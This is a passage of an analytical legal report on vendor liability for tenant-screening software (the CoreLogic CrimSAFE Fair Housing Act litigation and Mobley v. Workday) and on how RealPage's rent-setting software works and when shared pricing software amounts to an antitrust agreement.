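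The filter also kept many old or minor records from landlords. CoreLogic's unfiltered product, CrimCHECK, reported criminal records for 14 percent of one group of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported them for 6 percent of the same group. Some of the people CrimSAFE flagged would therefore have fared no better if their landlord had bought CrimCHECK instead.

CoreLogic still influenced what landlords chose. It decided which offences went into which row, mostly following FBI categories, and warned in its training slides that leaving boxes unset would lead to "high declines". When customers asked for advice, account managers told them what other landlords had chosen but did not recommend settings. In January 2019, CoreLogic gave WinnResidential a summary listing its current settings and suggesting that it "possibly increase" them if it was having trouble with a "criminal element" at its buildings.

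### Why the same judge ruled both ways

In August 2020, Judge Bryant refused to decide the race and national-origin claims without a trial. CoreLogic had marketed CrimSAFE as delivering a decision and had listed removing "human bias or judgment" among its benefits. CrimSAFE's categories also limited what landlords could decide. One category grouped traffic accidents with vandalism, though CoreLogic's own expert conceded that such accidents had no bearing on whether someone would be a good tenant.

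CoreLogic argued that its customers made the final decisions. Bryant replied that "parties cannot escape liability by sharing decision making and shielding one another." But she held only that a reasonable person could find that CoreLogic was one cause of the refusal.

At the trial in 2022, the plaintiffs had to prove that CoreLogic was responsible for the refusal. CoreLogic won an important factual dispute over who could see the full records. In 2020, the plaintiffs had relied on a training document suggesting that a landlord could hide the full records from all its employees. The trial evidence showed that every new user could see them by default, and that no customer had hidden them from everyone. WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff because it feared that leasing commissions would affect their decisions.

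Bryant ruled for CoreLogic in July 2023. She found that the landlord decided who saw the records, which records mattered, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant. She concluded that CoreLogic's connection to the refusal was too "tenuous" to count as making housing unavailable, which the Fair Housing Act forbids.

Bryant also found that no landlord using CrimSAFE could reasonably believe that CoreLogic made the landlord's decisions. This is the least convincing part of her ruling. In a 2015 proposal, CoreLogic had promised to deliver "an accept/decline leasing decision" to the landlord's staff, and a WinnResidential regional manager testified that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified. Bryant considered the "decline" wording mostly out of date. She did not find the manager credible, because he remembered little about the case and a more senior executive contradicted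 him.

The judge heard the witnesses, so her view of them deserves weight. But a better test of who was deciding would be how often WinnResidential accepted applicants after seeing "Record(s) Found", and her findings don't include that figure. They do show that CrimSAFE flagged 762 of the company's applicants in 2018, or 2.2 percent.

### The federal government's argument

In November 2023, the Justice Department and HUD asked the Second Circuit to send the case back for another look at causation. Their *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* began with the wording of the Act, which forbids refusing to rent because of race and also forbids "otherwise" making housing unavailable. They argued that the second prohibition would add little if it covered only the people who make the final decision.

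The government compared screening companies with insurers. Mortgage lenders usually require a buyer to insure the house, so an insurer that turns the buyer down can prevent the purchase. In 1992 another federal appeals court allowed a Fair Housing Act claim against an insurer on this basis, even though lenders required insurance by choice. The government argued that a favourable screening report had likewise become a condition of renting many apartments.

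It also proposed that a court could weigh how ArtSpace had used CrimSAFE's results, how often it departed from them, how other landlords behaved and how CoreLogic marketed the product. Suppose one landlord refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whom the software flags, and another refuses 50. Both can override the result, but the first rarely does. The government pointed out that CoreLogic's product would have little value if it did not influence landlords' decisions.

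The judges seemed doubtful at the November 2024 hearing and questioned the government's lawyer closely, according to *2nd Circ. Doubts Error In Tenant Screener's FHA Suit Win* (Steele, 2024).

### What the appeals court decided

On 20 February 2026, the Second Circuit agreed with the government that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude any class of defendant, so a company can be liable even if it is not a landlord. The Act also has no general exemption for decisions based on criminal records. If it did, Congress would not have needed to add an exception in 1988 for people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs.

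Bryant should therefore have asked whether Arroyo had proved proximate cause, instead of asking, as a preliminary question, whether the Act applied to CoreLogic. Proximate cause is part of the first step of a disparate-impact claim. But the judges thought she had answered the proximate-cause question in substance, and they saw no error in her answer.

They relied on a 2017 Supreme Court decision, *Bank of America v. Miami*, which requires a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Housing is so connected to the rest of life that one company's conduct can have distant effects, and Congress did not intend a remedy for all of them. Liability generally stops at the "first step" after the conduct. After CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, WinnResidential chose the settings, decided who could see the records and refused Mikhail, so the refusal was not the first step.

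Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented unfair refusals by withholding old records and charges that had not led to convictions. The judges answered that federal law allows screening companies to report charges for seven years and that supplying this information does not itself violate the Fair Housing Act.

She also relied on a theory from employment law called the *cat's paw*. Under this theory, an employer can be liable for a supervisor's bias if the supervisor makes false complaints about an employee and an unsuspecting executive dismisses the employee because of them. The judges said the theory applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for someone else. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information, selected by criteria that WinnResidential had chosen.

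The first-step rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because the number of steps depends on where the count starts. If the relevant conduct is supplying the software, several of WinnResidential's decisions came afterwards. If it is the 26 April report that disqualifying records existed, only the on-site manager's decision came between the report and the refusal. In 2020, Bryant had cited a Chicago judge who gave up counting steps because other courts considered the method too easy to manipulate. The Second Circuit's starting point makes sense for CrimSAFE because WinnResidential wrote the rule that flagged Mikhail, but it would make less sense if the vendor had written it.

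Proximate cause is also a factual finding, and appeals judges defer to such findings, so a trial judge with stronger evidence of a vendor's influence could reach a different result.

### The Center's claim and Mikhail's file

The Center had sued partly on behalf of Black applicants, which the Arroyos could not do because they are Latino. The Second Circuit dismissed the Center's claim for lack of *standing*, the requirement that a plaintiff have suffered an actual injury.

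For decades, fair housing groups relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman*, a 1982 case in which a group sued an apartment owner for giving it false information. Lower courts read the decision to mean that an organisation could sue if discrimination frustrated its mission and forced it to spend money in response. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug. It said that the owner in *Havens* had directly interfered with the group's housing counselling service, and that an organisation cannot create the injury it needs to sue by choosing to spend money opposing something.

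The Center had investigated CoreLogic, helped people it suspected had lost housing because of the company, and changed its training. The judges treated this work as a choice about priorities. Five months after the hearing, the Center tried to withdraw its claims, but the court refused and issued a ruling that now affects other groups in the circuit.

Such groups can still sue if they show that the defendant directly interfered with a service they provide. Legal Aid Chicago's argument that a landlord's ban undid its work sealing eviction records is closer to *Havens* than the Center's was, though another circuit's law governs Legal Aid Chicago's case. Groups can also represent individual applicants, but they would need a client from each racial group whose treatment they want to challenge.

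Mikhail also lost the one claim he had won at trial, which concerned access to his file. CoreLogic had told his mother that she needed a power of attorney, which he was too disabled to grant. Bryant had found that this requirement made it impossible for her to get the file between 30 June and 14 November 2016, and awarded $1,000 in statutory damages and $3,000 in punitive damages.

The appeals judges reversed that award because of what happened afterwards. On 14 November, CoreLogic told Carmen Arroyo that it would accept a certificate of her conservatorship with a visible court seal. The next day she sent another copy without a visible seal. She did not answer three messages and never supplied a valid copy. The judges concluded that she had not shown that the earlier demand kept her from getting the file. That reading of the evidence is defensible, but it means that CoreLogic owed a disabled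 man nothing after giving his representative an impossible instruction for more than four months.

The judges also rejected two disability claims. On the first, they found that Arroyo could not show that CoreLogic had a policy that disadvantaged disabled people, because its policy was to refer unusual requests to a supervisor and it had no record of a request from any other conservator. On the second, they found it unreasonable to expect CoreLogic to accept a certificate that was invalid on its face.

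### Where the decision applies

The decision binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Judges elsewhere may follow it but don't have to. Some other appeals courts read the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision as requiring even stronger proof of causation, so vendors would not necessarily do worse in those courts.

Law360's page tracking the case, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, lists no articles after 23 February 2026. No petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review seems to have followed. In January, the Supreme Court declined to hear a Second Circuit mortgage case that also concerned disparate impact and causation, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). Declining to hear a case does not mean that the justices agree with the lower court.

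The proximate-cause requirement comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Act, so applicants would still have to meet it if HUD deleted its disparate-impact regulation, as it has proposed. The National Association of Realtors opposed the deletion, according to NAR's *The Washington Report* (2026), and so did a coalition of 174 organisations, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026).

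### Filters, fixed scores and automatic refusals

A vendor that sells a filter like CrimSAFE is now in a strong legal position in the Second Circuit if the landlord chooses the criteria. But the way the vendor groups offences could still expose it to claims. Suppose a landlord wants to exclude vandals, and the filter flags an applicant for a traffic accident because the vendor put both offences in one category. She would have a better argument against the vendor than Mikhail had, because her landlord never wanted to exclude her, whereas WinnResidential had chosen to count theft charges. She would still have to show that the grouping had a disparate impact.

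A fixed score gives the vendor a larger role, because the landlord chooses a minimum score but not the formula. Judge Kelley's 2023 ruling against SafeRent does not settle whether that role is enough to make the vendor liable, because she ruled before either side had presented evidence.

If SafeRent's case had gone to trial under the Second Circuit's rule, both sides could have cited the CrimSAFE decision. The renters could have noted that the judges cleared CoreLogic partly because the screening policies "did not originate with" it, whereas a formula that leaves out housing vouchers does originate with the vendor. SafeRent could have answered that the landlord still chose the minimum score and made the final decision, so the refusal did not originate with SafeRent.

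The renters' reading is better, because SafeRent's could exclude too many defendants. If any later decision by someone else broke the chain of causation, an insurer would never be liable for making a house unavailable, since the lender decides whether to require insurance. Yet the Second Circuit cited the insurance cases with approval when it explained that defendants need not be housing providers. A landlord who follows a score without knowing how the vendor calculated it also looks more like a conduit than WinnResidential did. But the judges described the cat's paw theory in terms of discriminatory intent, and a vendor whose formula merely has a disparate impact may have none. No appeals court seems to have decided this question for a tenant-screening score.

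Mikhail's report shows how close the two kinds of product can be. Bryant noted that its credit section used words such as "decline" while its criminal section used "Record(s) Found", and inferred that CoreLogic did not intend the criminal result as a decision. By the same reasoning, the credit result looks much more like a decision. Bryant did not have to consider whether CoreLogic would be responsible for a refusal based on a credit result, because Mikhail's was an acceptance with conditions.

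When software refuses an applicant automatically, nobody at the landlord's office makes a separate decision. If the vendor also wrote the rule, the refusal results directly from the vendor's conduct, and the vendor has little basis for disputing causation. If the landlord wrote the rule, the vendor can argue that it only carried out instructions. That argument would be weaker than CoreLogic's defence, because the software would issue the refusal as well as apply the landlord's rule.

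CrimSAFE could come close to working this way. Landlords could set it to email refusal letters after a delay, during which they could cancel them. WinnResidential used this feature for a time, though not at ArtSpace. Bryant regarded the delay as an opportunity to review the application. But if a landlord never opens the records, the refusal is still automatic, so a court should ask how many letters the landlord cancelled.

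### Agency and the Workday case

An *agent* is someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. In *Mobley v. Workday*, this idea gave job applicants a way to sue a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring software and never got one.

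Federal employment law applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions, but it defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. In May 2025, Lin let Mobley pursue the age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

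Renters do not need this theory to sue a vendor under the Fair Housing Act, because the Act does not limit who can be a defendant. Bryant wrote in 2020 that an agency relationship is neither necessary nor sufficient for proximate cause. Courts have still made a similar distinction in both areas of law. Lin distinguished software that takes part in choosing candidates from software that only carries out an employer's instructions, and the Second Circuit treated CrimSAFE as the latter kind.

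In housing, agency mainly affects who else is liable. The Supreme Court held in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003) that ordinary agency rules apply under the Act, so a landlord can be liable for discrimination by its agent. If a vendor screens applicants as the landlord's agent, an applicant may be able to sue the landlord for what the vendor did. For the vendor to be liable for the landlord's conduct under the same rules, the landlord would have to be acting as the vendor's agent, which is rarely plausible. In a footnote to her 2023 decision, Bryant noted that the plaintiffs had not tried to hold CoreLogic liable for its customers' conduct, and that the evidence would not have supported such a claim.

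CoreLogic's contract with WinnResidential stated that CoreLogic was not its agent. Such a clause is evidence of what the companies intended, but courts also look at how they worked together, so a vendor that rejects applicants for a landlord cannot rely on the clause alone.

### What the landlord still answers for

WinnResidential blamed its ignorance on CoreLogic, while CoreLogic argued that WinnResidential controlled the settings and made the final decision. The appeals court accepted CoreLogic's argument. But not knowing why a report is unfavourable does not necessarily protect a landlord from liability for a policy with an unjustified disparate impact. The judges did not decide whether WinnResidential's policies had such an impact, because it was not a defendant.

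The contract also made WinnResidential solely responsible for using the reports lawfully. WinnResidential had to send any notice of refusal and consider a reasonable exception for a disabled applicant. The duty to consider an exception gave the Arroyos their practical remedy. Mikhail's move and the $50,000 followed a complaint about his disability that did not require proof of a racial disparity.

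A landlord using a fixed score is in a more awkward position because it must justify a practice it may not understand, and the evidence it needs may be with a vendor that keeps the formula secret. The landlord can protect itself by asking for that evidence before buying the score, or by reading the underlying records and writing down its own reasons. Otherwise it carries the legal risk of a decision it has largely left to the vendor.

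The CrimSAFE ruling makes it harder for applicants to change a widely used product with one lawsuit. WinnResidential managed 16 properties in Connecticut, but CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE to the managers of more than 120, and a judgment against CoreLogic could have changed the options available at all of them. An applicant who can sue only her landlord has to prove which settings that landlord used, whom it refused and why. An applicant at a building with a different manager then has to prove the same things about that manager.

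## How rent-setting software reaches its recommendation

RealPage, like the screening vendors, says its customers make the final decision. But a landlord who uses its rent-setting software may also supply data that RealPage uses to advise other landlords nearby, so it is harder to say whose judgement a rent reflects.

Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from two sources. One is an investigation published in October 2022 by the news organisation ProPublica, which drew on interviews with former employees and the software's developers. The other, fuller source is the Department of Justice's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which quotes internal documents and testimony. RealPage agreed to settle before any trial, so the complaint's claims remain allegations, even where it quotes the company's employees.

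### Three products

RealPage bought an early version of its first product, YieldStar, from the landlord Camden Property Trust, and in 2004 it hired Jeffrey Roper to improve it. Roper had managed pricing at Alaska Airlines in the 1980s, when airlines began using common software to share planned fares. Eight airlines later settled government price-fixing cases. Roper told ProPublica that YieldStar needed a lot of data, so he built a "master data warehouse" that drew on clients' records from other RealPage products. He said he had been careful not to misuse private data.

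Donald Davidoff, who developed a rival program called Lease Rent Options (LRO), said he used public market data to head off concerns about collusion. RealPage bought LRO in 2017. Its newest product, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), is YieldStar's successor and shares much of its code. According to the complaint, the three products differ mainly in how they use information about competitors:

| | YieldStar | AIRM | LRO |
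|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of competitors' rents | Lease records that RealPage collects from its clients | The same | Figures the landlord types in each week |
| Do competitors' nonpublic data train the model? | No | Yes | Not alleged |
| Do competitors' nonpublic data affect the recommended rent? | Yes | Yes | Only if the landlord, or an optional RealPage phone survey, supplies them |

The last cell matters because a landlord using LRO can type in rents from a public website or rents that a competitor disclosed over the phone. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the Justice Department treated LRO as a less restrictive alternative to the other two products, while the attorney general of Washington, D.C., alleged that RealPage had programmed it to be anticompetitive. Government lawyers also disagreed about whether RealPage was retiring LRO. The Justice Department had said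 RealPage planned to retire it by the end of 2024, but in December 2025 the department still listed it among the products on sale.

In its 2018 training slides for LRO, RealPage said that filling in competitors' rents for customers who wanted this "could be considered price collusion". The Justice Department argued that YieldStar and AIRM do the same thing. However, an LRO customer would have seen a particular competitor's rent, whereas YieldStar and AIRM use the figures without displaying them.

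### What landlords supply

YieldStar and AIRM collect data from each client every night. The Department of Justice said this data included the rent in each lease after discounts, the length of the lease, the apartment's features, and the number of people who had visited or applied. The programs also had data on renewals, which landlords do not advertise.

RealPage had much more data than its pricing customers provided. Its pricing programs, YieldStar and AIRM, covered buildings with about 3 million apartments, but its contracts for other products, such as property-management software, gave it records on more than 16 million. It also made over 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents and occupancy. A landlord who set rents without the pricing programs could therefore still supply data that RealPage used to advise a competitor.

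RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) says that the outside rent data is aggregated and anonymised, and that clients cannot see a competitor's actual rents. Former employees told ProPublica the same about the unpublished data. The Justice Department did not claim otherwise, but objected that a landlord can benefit from a recommendation based on a competitor's rent without seeing that rent.

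### From a forecast to a rent

The software first prices a *floor plan*, a group of similar apartments such as a building's one-bedrooms. The complaint describes roughly these steps:

1. RealPage trains AIRM on millions of past leases and applications from many landlords, three or four times a year. One of its models predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply, and two others predict whether a current tenant will renew.
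2. Each night, AIRM applies what it has learned to the building's own records and forecasts how many apartments will become vacant and how many people will apply.
3. The software compares actual leasing with the number of leases the building needs. If leasing is behind, it considers a lower rent, and if leasing is ahead, a higher one.
4. It looks at similar floor plans nearby and calculates a lowest and highest market rent. If both have risen, it may recommend an increase to keep the building's place in that range.
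5. It estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, and uses this to choose the size of the change.

Suppose a building needs eight new leases this month and its one-bedrooms rent for $1,800. If the software predicts that eight people would still sign at $1,850, it can recommend the extra $50. A landlord without the software's data might have risked an increase of only $10. According to the complaint, RealPage told a client that its estimates could justify "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for that day".

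The parties disagree about the fourth step. In its 2022 document, RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand determine whether its rent should change, and that outside data help determine only the size of the change. The Justice Department alleged that the software could recommend an increase because competitors' rents had moved, even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance. If that is right, RealPage's public description left out one of the main ways one landlord's rent affects another's.

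Some buildings are too new to have enough records for the fifth step, so the software uses data from a similar property, called a *surrogate*. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80 percent of its properties. If two competing buildings have the same surrogates, their demand estimates will be similar, so they will tend to get similar recommendations.

After the manager enters a rent for the floor plan, the software prices each apartment, adjusting for features such as a good view, for how long the apartment has been empty, and for the length of the lease. If many leases will end next June, for example, it may set a higher rent for a lease that also ends then, to encourage the tenant to choose a different length. This helps the landlord avoid having too many empty apartments at once, which would push rents down.

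A landlord can base this last adjustment on when its own leases and its competitors' leases end. The complaint says one large landlord used competitors' lease dates at 98 percent of its properties, and that the adjustment applied even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent for the floor plan. In 2022, RealPage said its software did not consider how many apartments were available at other properties. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, unless RealPage meant only apartments available at the time.

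### Rules that limit rent cuts

RealPage says its software recommends decreases every day, and the Justice Department did not deny that it sometimes does. The dispute is about whether it cuts rents as far as a building's own situation would justify. The complaint describes several rules, which RealPage called "guardrails", that override the ordinary calculation:

- The software would not recommend a rent below the lowest market rent from step 4, but it could go above the highest.
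- If it predicted that a building could not reach its target number of leases, "revenue protection" lowered the target instead of the rent.
- Once a floor plan reached its target, "sold-out mode" recommended the highest rent that competitors were charging. Before 2022 it had used 95 percent of the floor plan's own recent high.
- If the best rent for today would bring in less revenue than yesterday's, the "governor" recommended the recent average instead.

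An invented example shows how the first two rules could work together. Suppose competitors' one-bedrooms rent for $1,800 to $2,300 a month, and a building needs ten leases. The software predicts ten leases at $1,700, seven at $1,800 and six at $1,900. The building would collect $17,000 a month at $1,700, but the software cannot go below $1,800. It lowers the target to seven leases and recommends $1,800, which brings in $12,600. The landlord collects $4,400 less a month, and three people who would have rented at $1,700 go elsewhere.

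A landlord might avoid the cut because current tenants could see the $1,700 listing and ask for the same rent, or because the forecast could be wrong. But some clients were unhappy with the result. One told RealPage in June 2023 that "something in your model is broken" because rents were not falling despite many vacancies during the busy season. RealPage replied that the model's forecast showed more money coming from leasing fewer apartments at higher prices.

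In a June statement, RealPage (2024) said its software never recommends keeping vacant apartments off the market, and that properties using it consistently have lower vacancy rates than the national average. Both claims could be true without answering the complaint. A landlord can advertise every apartment at a rent that will fill only some of them. And the national average includes many buildings unlike those of RealPage's clients, so it doesn't show how full the clients' buildings would have been without the software.

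In 2017, ProPublica reported, RealPage's then chief executive told investors about a company with more than 40,000 apartments that had aimed for 97 or 98 percent occupancy. Using YieldStar, the company operated at 95 percent and its revenue rose by 3 to 4 percent. If that increase came from the same apartments, the rent per occupied apartment must have risen by roughly 5 to 7 percent. This is a single example chosen by an executive promoting the product, but it shows that RealPage was willing to present lower occupancy as a success.

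### Accepting or overriding the recommendation

Each morning the building's manager can accept the recommended rent, keep yesterday's or enter a different one. The Department of Justice alleged that RealPage made accepting much easier by letting managers accept many recommendations at once but requiring them to reject each one individually and give a business reason.

Rejections went to a pricing adviser, who worked either for RealPage or, with RealPage certification, for the landlord. If the manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising, the adviser would take the disagreement to the manager's boss. Roper told ProPublica that one reason for involving people outside the building was that leasing agents were often peers of the renters, and there was "way too much empathy going on".

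Landlords could also have the software accept its recommendations automatically. By default, this *auto-accept* feature allowed changes of up to 3 percent in a day and 8 percent in a week, so a $2,000 rent could reach $2,160 within a week without anyone at the building approving the increase. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. According to the complaint, RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn it on with limits of zero, which had no immediate effect but meant the advisers later had to negotiate only the limits.

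The published acceptance rates seem to contradict each other:

| Source | Share of recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| Former employees, ProPublica | As many as 90% |
| RealPage, 2022 | About 80–95% expected |
| RealPage, 2024 | Less than 50% for new leases |
| Justice Department, using RealPage's definition | 40–50% on average for new leases, January 2017 to June 2023 |

Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reported the 2024 figure, which covers YieldStar and AIRM. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how acceptance is defined. The Justice Department said RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1 percent of it. If the software recommends $2,000 and the manager chooses $1,975, that counts as a rejection. Nearly 60 percent of final rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within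 5 percent.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks for the department's claim that the software strongly influences landlords. If the software usually recommends small daily changes, a manager who ignored it and kept yesterday's rent would often end up within 5 percent of the recommendation. RealPage's low acceptance rate is similarly weak evidence that managers set rents independently, because a manager who would have charged $1,800 might settle on $1,950 after seeing a recommendation of $2,000. Measuring the software's influence would require knowing what managers would have charged without seeing a recommendation.

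Nicole Lott, a former property manager near Dallas, described such a compromise to ProPublica. When her building adopted YieldStar, the software recommended steep increases and leasing "slowed down to a crawl". She and her colleagues asked for a review, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. She said staff had been right about some rents and might have been wrong about others.

### Whose revenue the software maximises

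The software could be designed to maximise the revenue of one building, of all the buildings that one client controls, or of all RealPage's clients in an area. RealPage says it is designed for one building. Its 2022 document describes finding the best balance between rents and vacancies "at the particular property".

The Justice Department's most striking evidence for the idea that the software maximises competing landlords' combined revenue comes from a RealPage vice president. He said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that held the industry down, and that landlords using the software would probably "move in unison versus against each other". These remarks show what at least one executive thought the product achieved, but they do not describe its code. None of the calculations in the complaint maximises the landlords' combined revenue.

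The difference matters because a landlord who raises the rent loses some tenants to competitors. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings. If one charges *p* and the other charges *r*, the first lets this many apartments:

q = 100 − p + 0.2r

In a simple example, two landlords compete for tenants and have no costs. Each time the first landlord raises its rent by $30, it loses one tenant, and for every ten tenants it loses, its rival gains two. A program that maximises the landlords' joint revenue includes the rival's gain in its calculation, while one that maximises only the first landlord's revenue does not.

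If each landlord prices separately, the first maximises p × (100 − p + 0.2r). For any given rent at the other building, its best choice is p = 50 + 0.1r. The buildings are identical, so both end up with the same rent, and p = 50 + 0.1p gives 55.6. To maximise joint revenue, they would instead choose the common rent that makes p × (100 − 0.8p) as large as possible, which is 62.5:

| Objective | Monthly rent | Apartments let per building | Monthly revenue per building |
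|---|---|---|---|
| Each building's own revenue | $1,667 | 55.6 | $92,593 |
| Both buildings' joint revenue | $1,875 | 50 | $93,750 |

Joint pricing raises rents by 12.5 percent and reduces the number of apartments rented by 10 percent, while each landlord gains only 1.25 percent.

Each landlord would also have a reason to undercut the other. If one kept its rent at $1,875, the other could charge about $1,688, rent out 56 apartments and collect $94,922. A landlord therefore has little reason to buy a program that recommends $1,875 unless it expects its rival to follow the same program or the program is useful in some other way.

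Joint pricing would make little difference unless RealPage's clients had a substantial share of a local market. According to Multifamily Dive, RealPage's lawyers argued that at least 30 or 40 percent of the apartments in a market would have to use YieldStar or AIRM before the software could raise rents above the competitive level. ProPublica found that ten companies managed 70 percent of the apartments in larger buildings in one Seattle ZIP code, and that all ten used RealPage's pricing software somewhere. They may not have used it in every building, so those ten companies priced at most 70 percent of these apartments with it.

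### Why the rent does not reveal the objective

A tenant who gets an offer of $1,875 cannot tell which calculation produced it. In the two-building example, at least four situations lead to the same rent:

| Situation | Rent | Apartments let per building |
|---|---|---|
| The software maximises two competitors' joint revenue | $1,875 | 50 |
| One company owns both buildings and prices them together | $1,875 | 50 |
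| Each building maximises its own revenue, but demand is stronger (112.5 instead of 100 in the formula) | $1,875 | 62.5 |
| Each building tries to maximise its own revenue, but the software thinks a $30 increase loses 0.9 of a tenant instead of one | $1,875 | 50 |

In the second situation there are no competitors to coordinate, and in the third the area has become more popular. The fourth is a mistake, which is more likely to affect both buildings if they use the same model. Knowing how many apartments were rented would help identify the third situation, but not distinguish between the other three. The manager might not know which situation applies either, because the software shows a recommended rent and some of the data behind it, but not the full calculation.

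RealPage's code and design documents would be better evidence. An investigator could check whether the quantity that the program maximises includes other landlords' revenue. Even if the main calculation considers only one building, a guardrail that keeps rents above competitors' lowest rent can reduce competition, so the guardrails would still need explaining. It would therefore help to know why RealPage changed sold-out mode in 2022 and what any tests showed about the effect on revenue. Under the settlement, the Department of Justice may inspect the code and request documents explaining how the software sets prices.

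If a model has learned its settings from data, reading the code may not be enough to show how it sets rents. An investigator could also run the software, keeping everything about one building the same and raising only its rival's rent. In the example, a program that maximises one building's revenue would respond to a $30 increase next door by adding $3 to the rent. A program that maximises the two buildings' joint revenue would add $6, because it also counts the tenants who go to the rival instead. A program that kept the building's place in the market might add the full $30. Property records would show whether both buildings had the same owner.

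Real software would be harder to test, because a competitor's higher rent may also be a sign that more people want to live in the area. A landlord who raises rent in response may be making a sensible prediction about demand for their own building.

In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing* (2024), the economist Joseph Harrington proposes a test based on how many competitors use the same vendor. He starts from the fact that a vendor designs its software to make money from selling it, not from renting apartments. In his model, if landlords decide independently whether to buy the software, the vendor does best with a program that sets the same average rent however many of them adopt it. If landlords coordinate their decisions, the average rent among users rises with the number of users.

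The first result holds because a landlord who refuses the software also benefits when its rivals charge more, as the landlord charging $1,688 did. Higher rents across the market therefore do not make an independent landlord willing to pay more for the program, so the vendor has less reason to reduce competition among its customers than one might expect.

Harrington's model assumes there are so many firms that no single one affects the design of the software. This assumption fits a city with thousands of small landlords better than a neighbourhood where ten companies manage most of the large buildings. Harrington disclosed that a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel pricing had retained him after he started the study. He said nobody had funded the study and no client or other interested party had reviewed the paper.

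Researchers can try a version of this test with public data on rents and on which buildings use the software. A more direct version would check whether the program itself recommends higher prices when more competitors use it, across many levels of demand, as Harrington (2026) suggests in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*. That requires access to the vendor's algorithm, which renters who sue can normally get only after a judge allows their case to proceed.

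## When using the same pricing software amounts to an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, not high prices alone, so renters who sue over pricing software must show that landlords agreed with each other, not just with the vendor. Renters usually have to describe that agreement before they can examine the software, and judges have disagreed about how much they need to allege.

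### What counts as an agreement

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel-room pricing software, the Third Circuit described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken.

Suppose Ann and Ben own apartment buildings on the same street and both charge $1,800. Ann texts Ben that she will charge $1,900 if he does, and he replies with a thumbs-up. They have agreed, and the texts are direct evidence of it. If Ann instead raises her rent on her own, and Ben sees her listing and matches it, their tenants still pay $1,900, but this is *parallel conduct*. It is lawful even if Ann expected Ben to follow and both know that undercutting would start a price war.

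Conspirators rarely put their agreement in writing, so plaintiffs usually rely on indirect evidence. They have to show parallel conduct and *plus factors*, which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. For example, if Ann raised her rent while a third of her apartments stood empty, she would be acting against her own interest unless she knew that Ben would do the same. Courts also consider whether the landlords had a motive to conspire and whether they exchanged information.

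Ann and Ben might email each other the rents in their signed leases every Friday. Such an *information exchange* is not automatically illegal, but a court can rule it illegal if it harms competition. It can also be a plus factor, because it lets each landlord check whether the other is keeping to an agreed rent.

Suppose Ann, Ben and three other owners all hire the same pricing consultant. She is the hub, and her five contracts are the spokes. If the owners also understand that all of them will charge what she recommends, that understanding is the rim, and they have formed a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. Without a rim, they are only five owners with the same consultant. Most of the software cases have depended on whether the plaintiffs plausibly alleged a rim.

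### Automatic condemnation or a study of effects

Once plaintiffs have shown an agreement, a court asks whether it unreasonably restrains trade. Under the per se rule, courts automatically treat a few types of agreement as unreasonable, including agreements between competitors to fix prices. If landlords Ann and Ben agreed to charge $1,900, they could not defend themselves by showing that they owned only 40 of the city's 10,000 apartments or that $1,900 was a fair rent.

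Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Suppose ten landlords exchange their signed rents but each decides what to charge. The case would then go through three steps:

1. The renters define the market and show that the exchange substantially harmed competition in it. This is difficult if the ten landlords own 500 of the 10,000 apartments, because tenants can go elsewhere, and much easier if they own 6,000.
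2. The landlords respond with a benefit to competition, such as better forecasts that help them fill apartments faster.
3. The renters can still win by showing that the landlords could get the same benefit in a less harmful way, for instance by using public listings.

The present position on pricing software looks roughly like this:

| Situation | Present legal position |
|---|---|
| Competitors use the same software, which has only public data about the others | Lawful, unless they have also agreed with each other |
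| Each also supplies private data that shapes the others' recommendations | Disputed. Several judges have let such claims proceed, but there seems to be no final finding of liability |
| They also promise each other to follow the recommendations | Unlawful price fixing |
| Separate programs learn to charge high rents without any contact | Lawful, because there is no agreement |

### The same software with public data

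Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued Cendyn, which sells a room-pricing program called GuestRev, and several hotels that used it. The program came from Rainmaker, the company that sold LRO to RealPage. The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed to follow the program's recommendations. The trial judge dismissed that claim, and the guests abandoned it on appeal. That left only their argument that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices.

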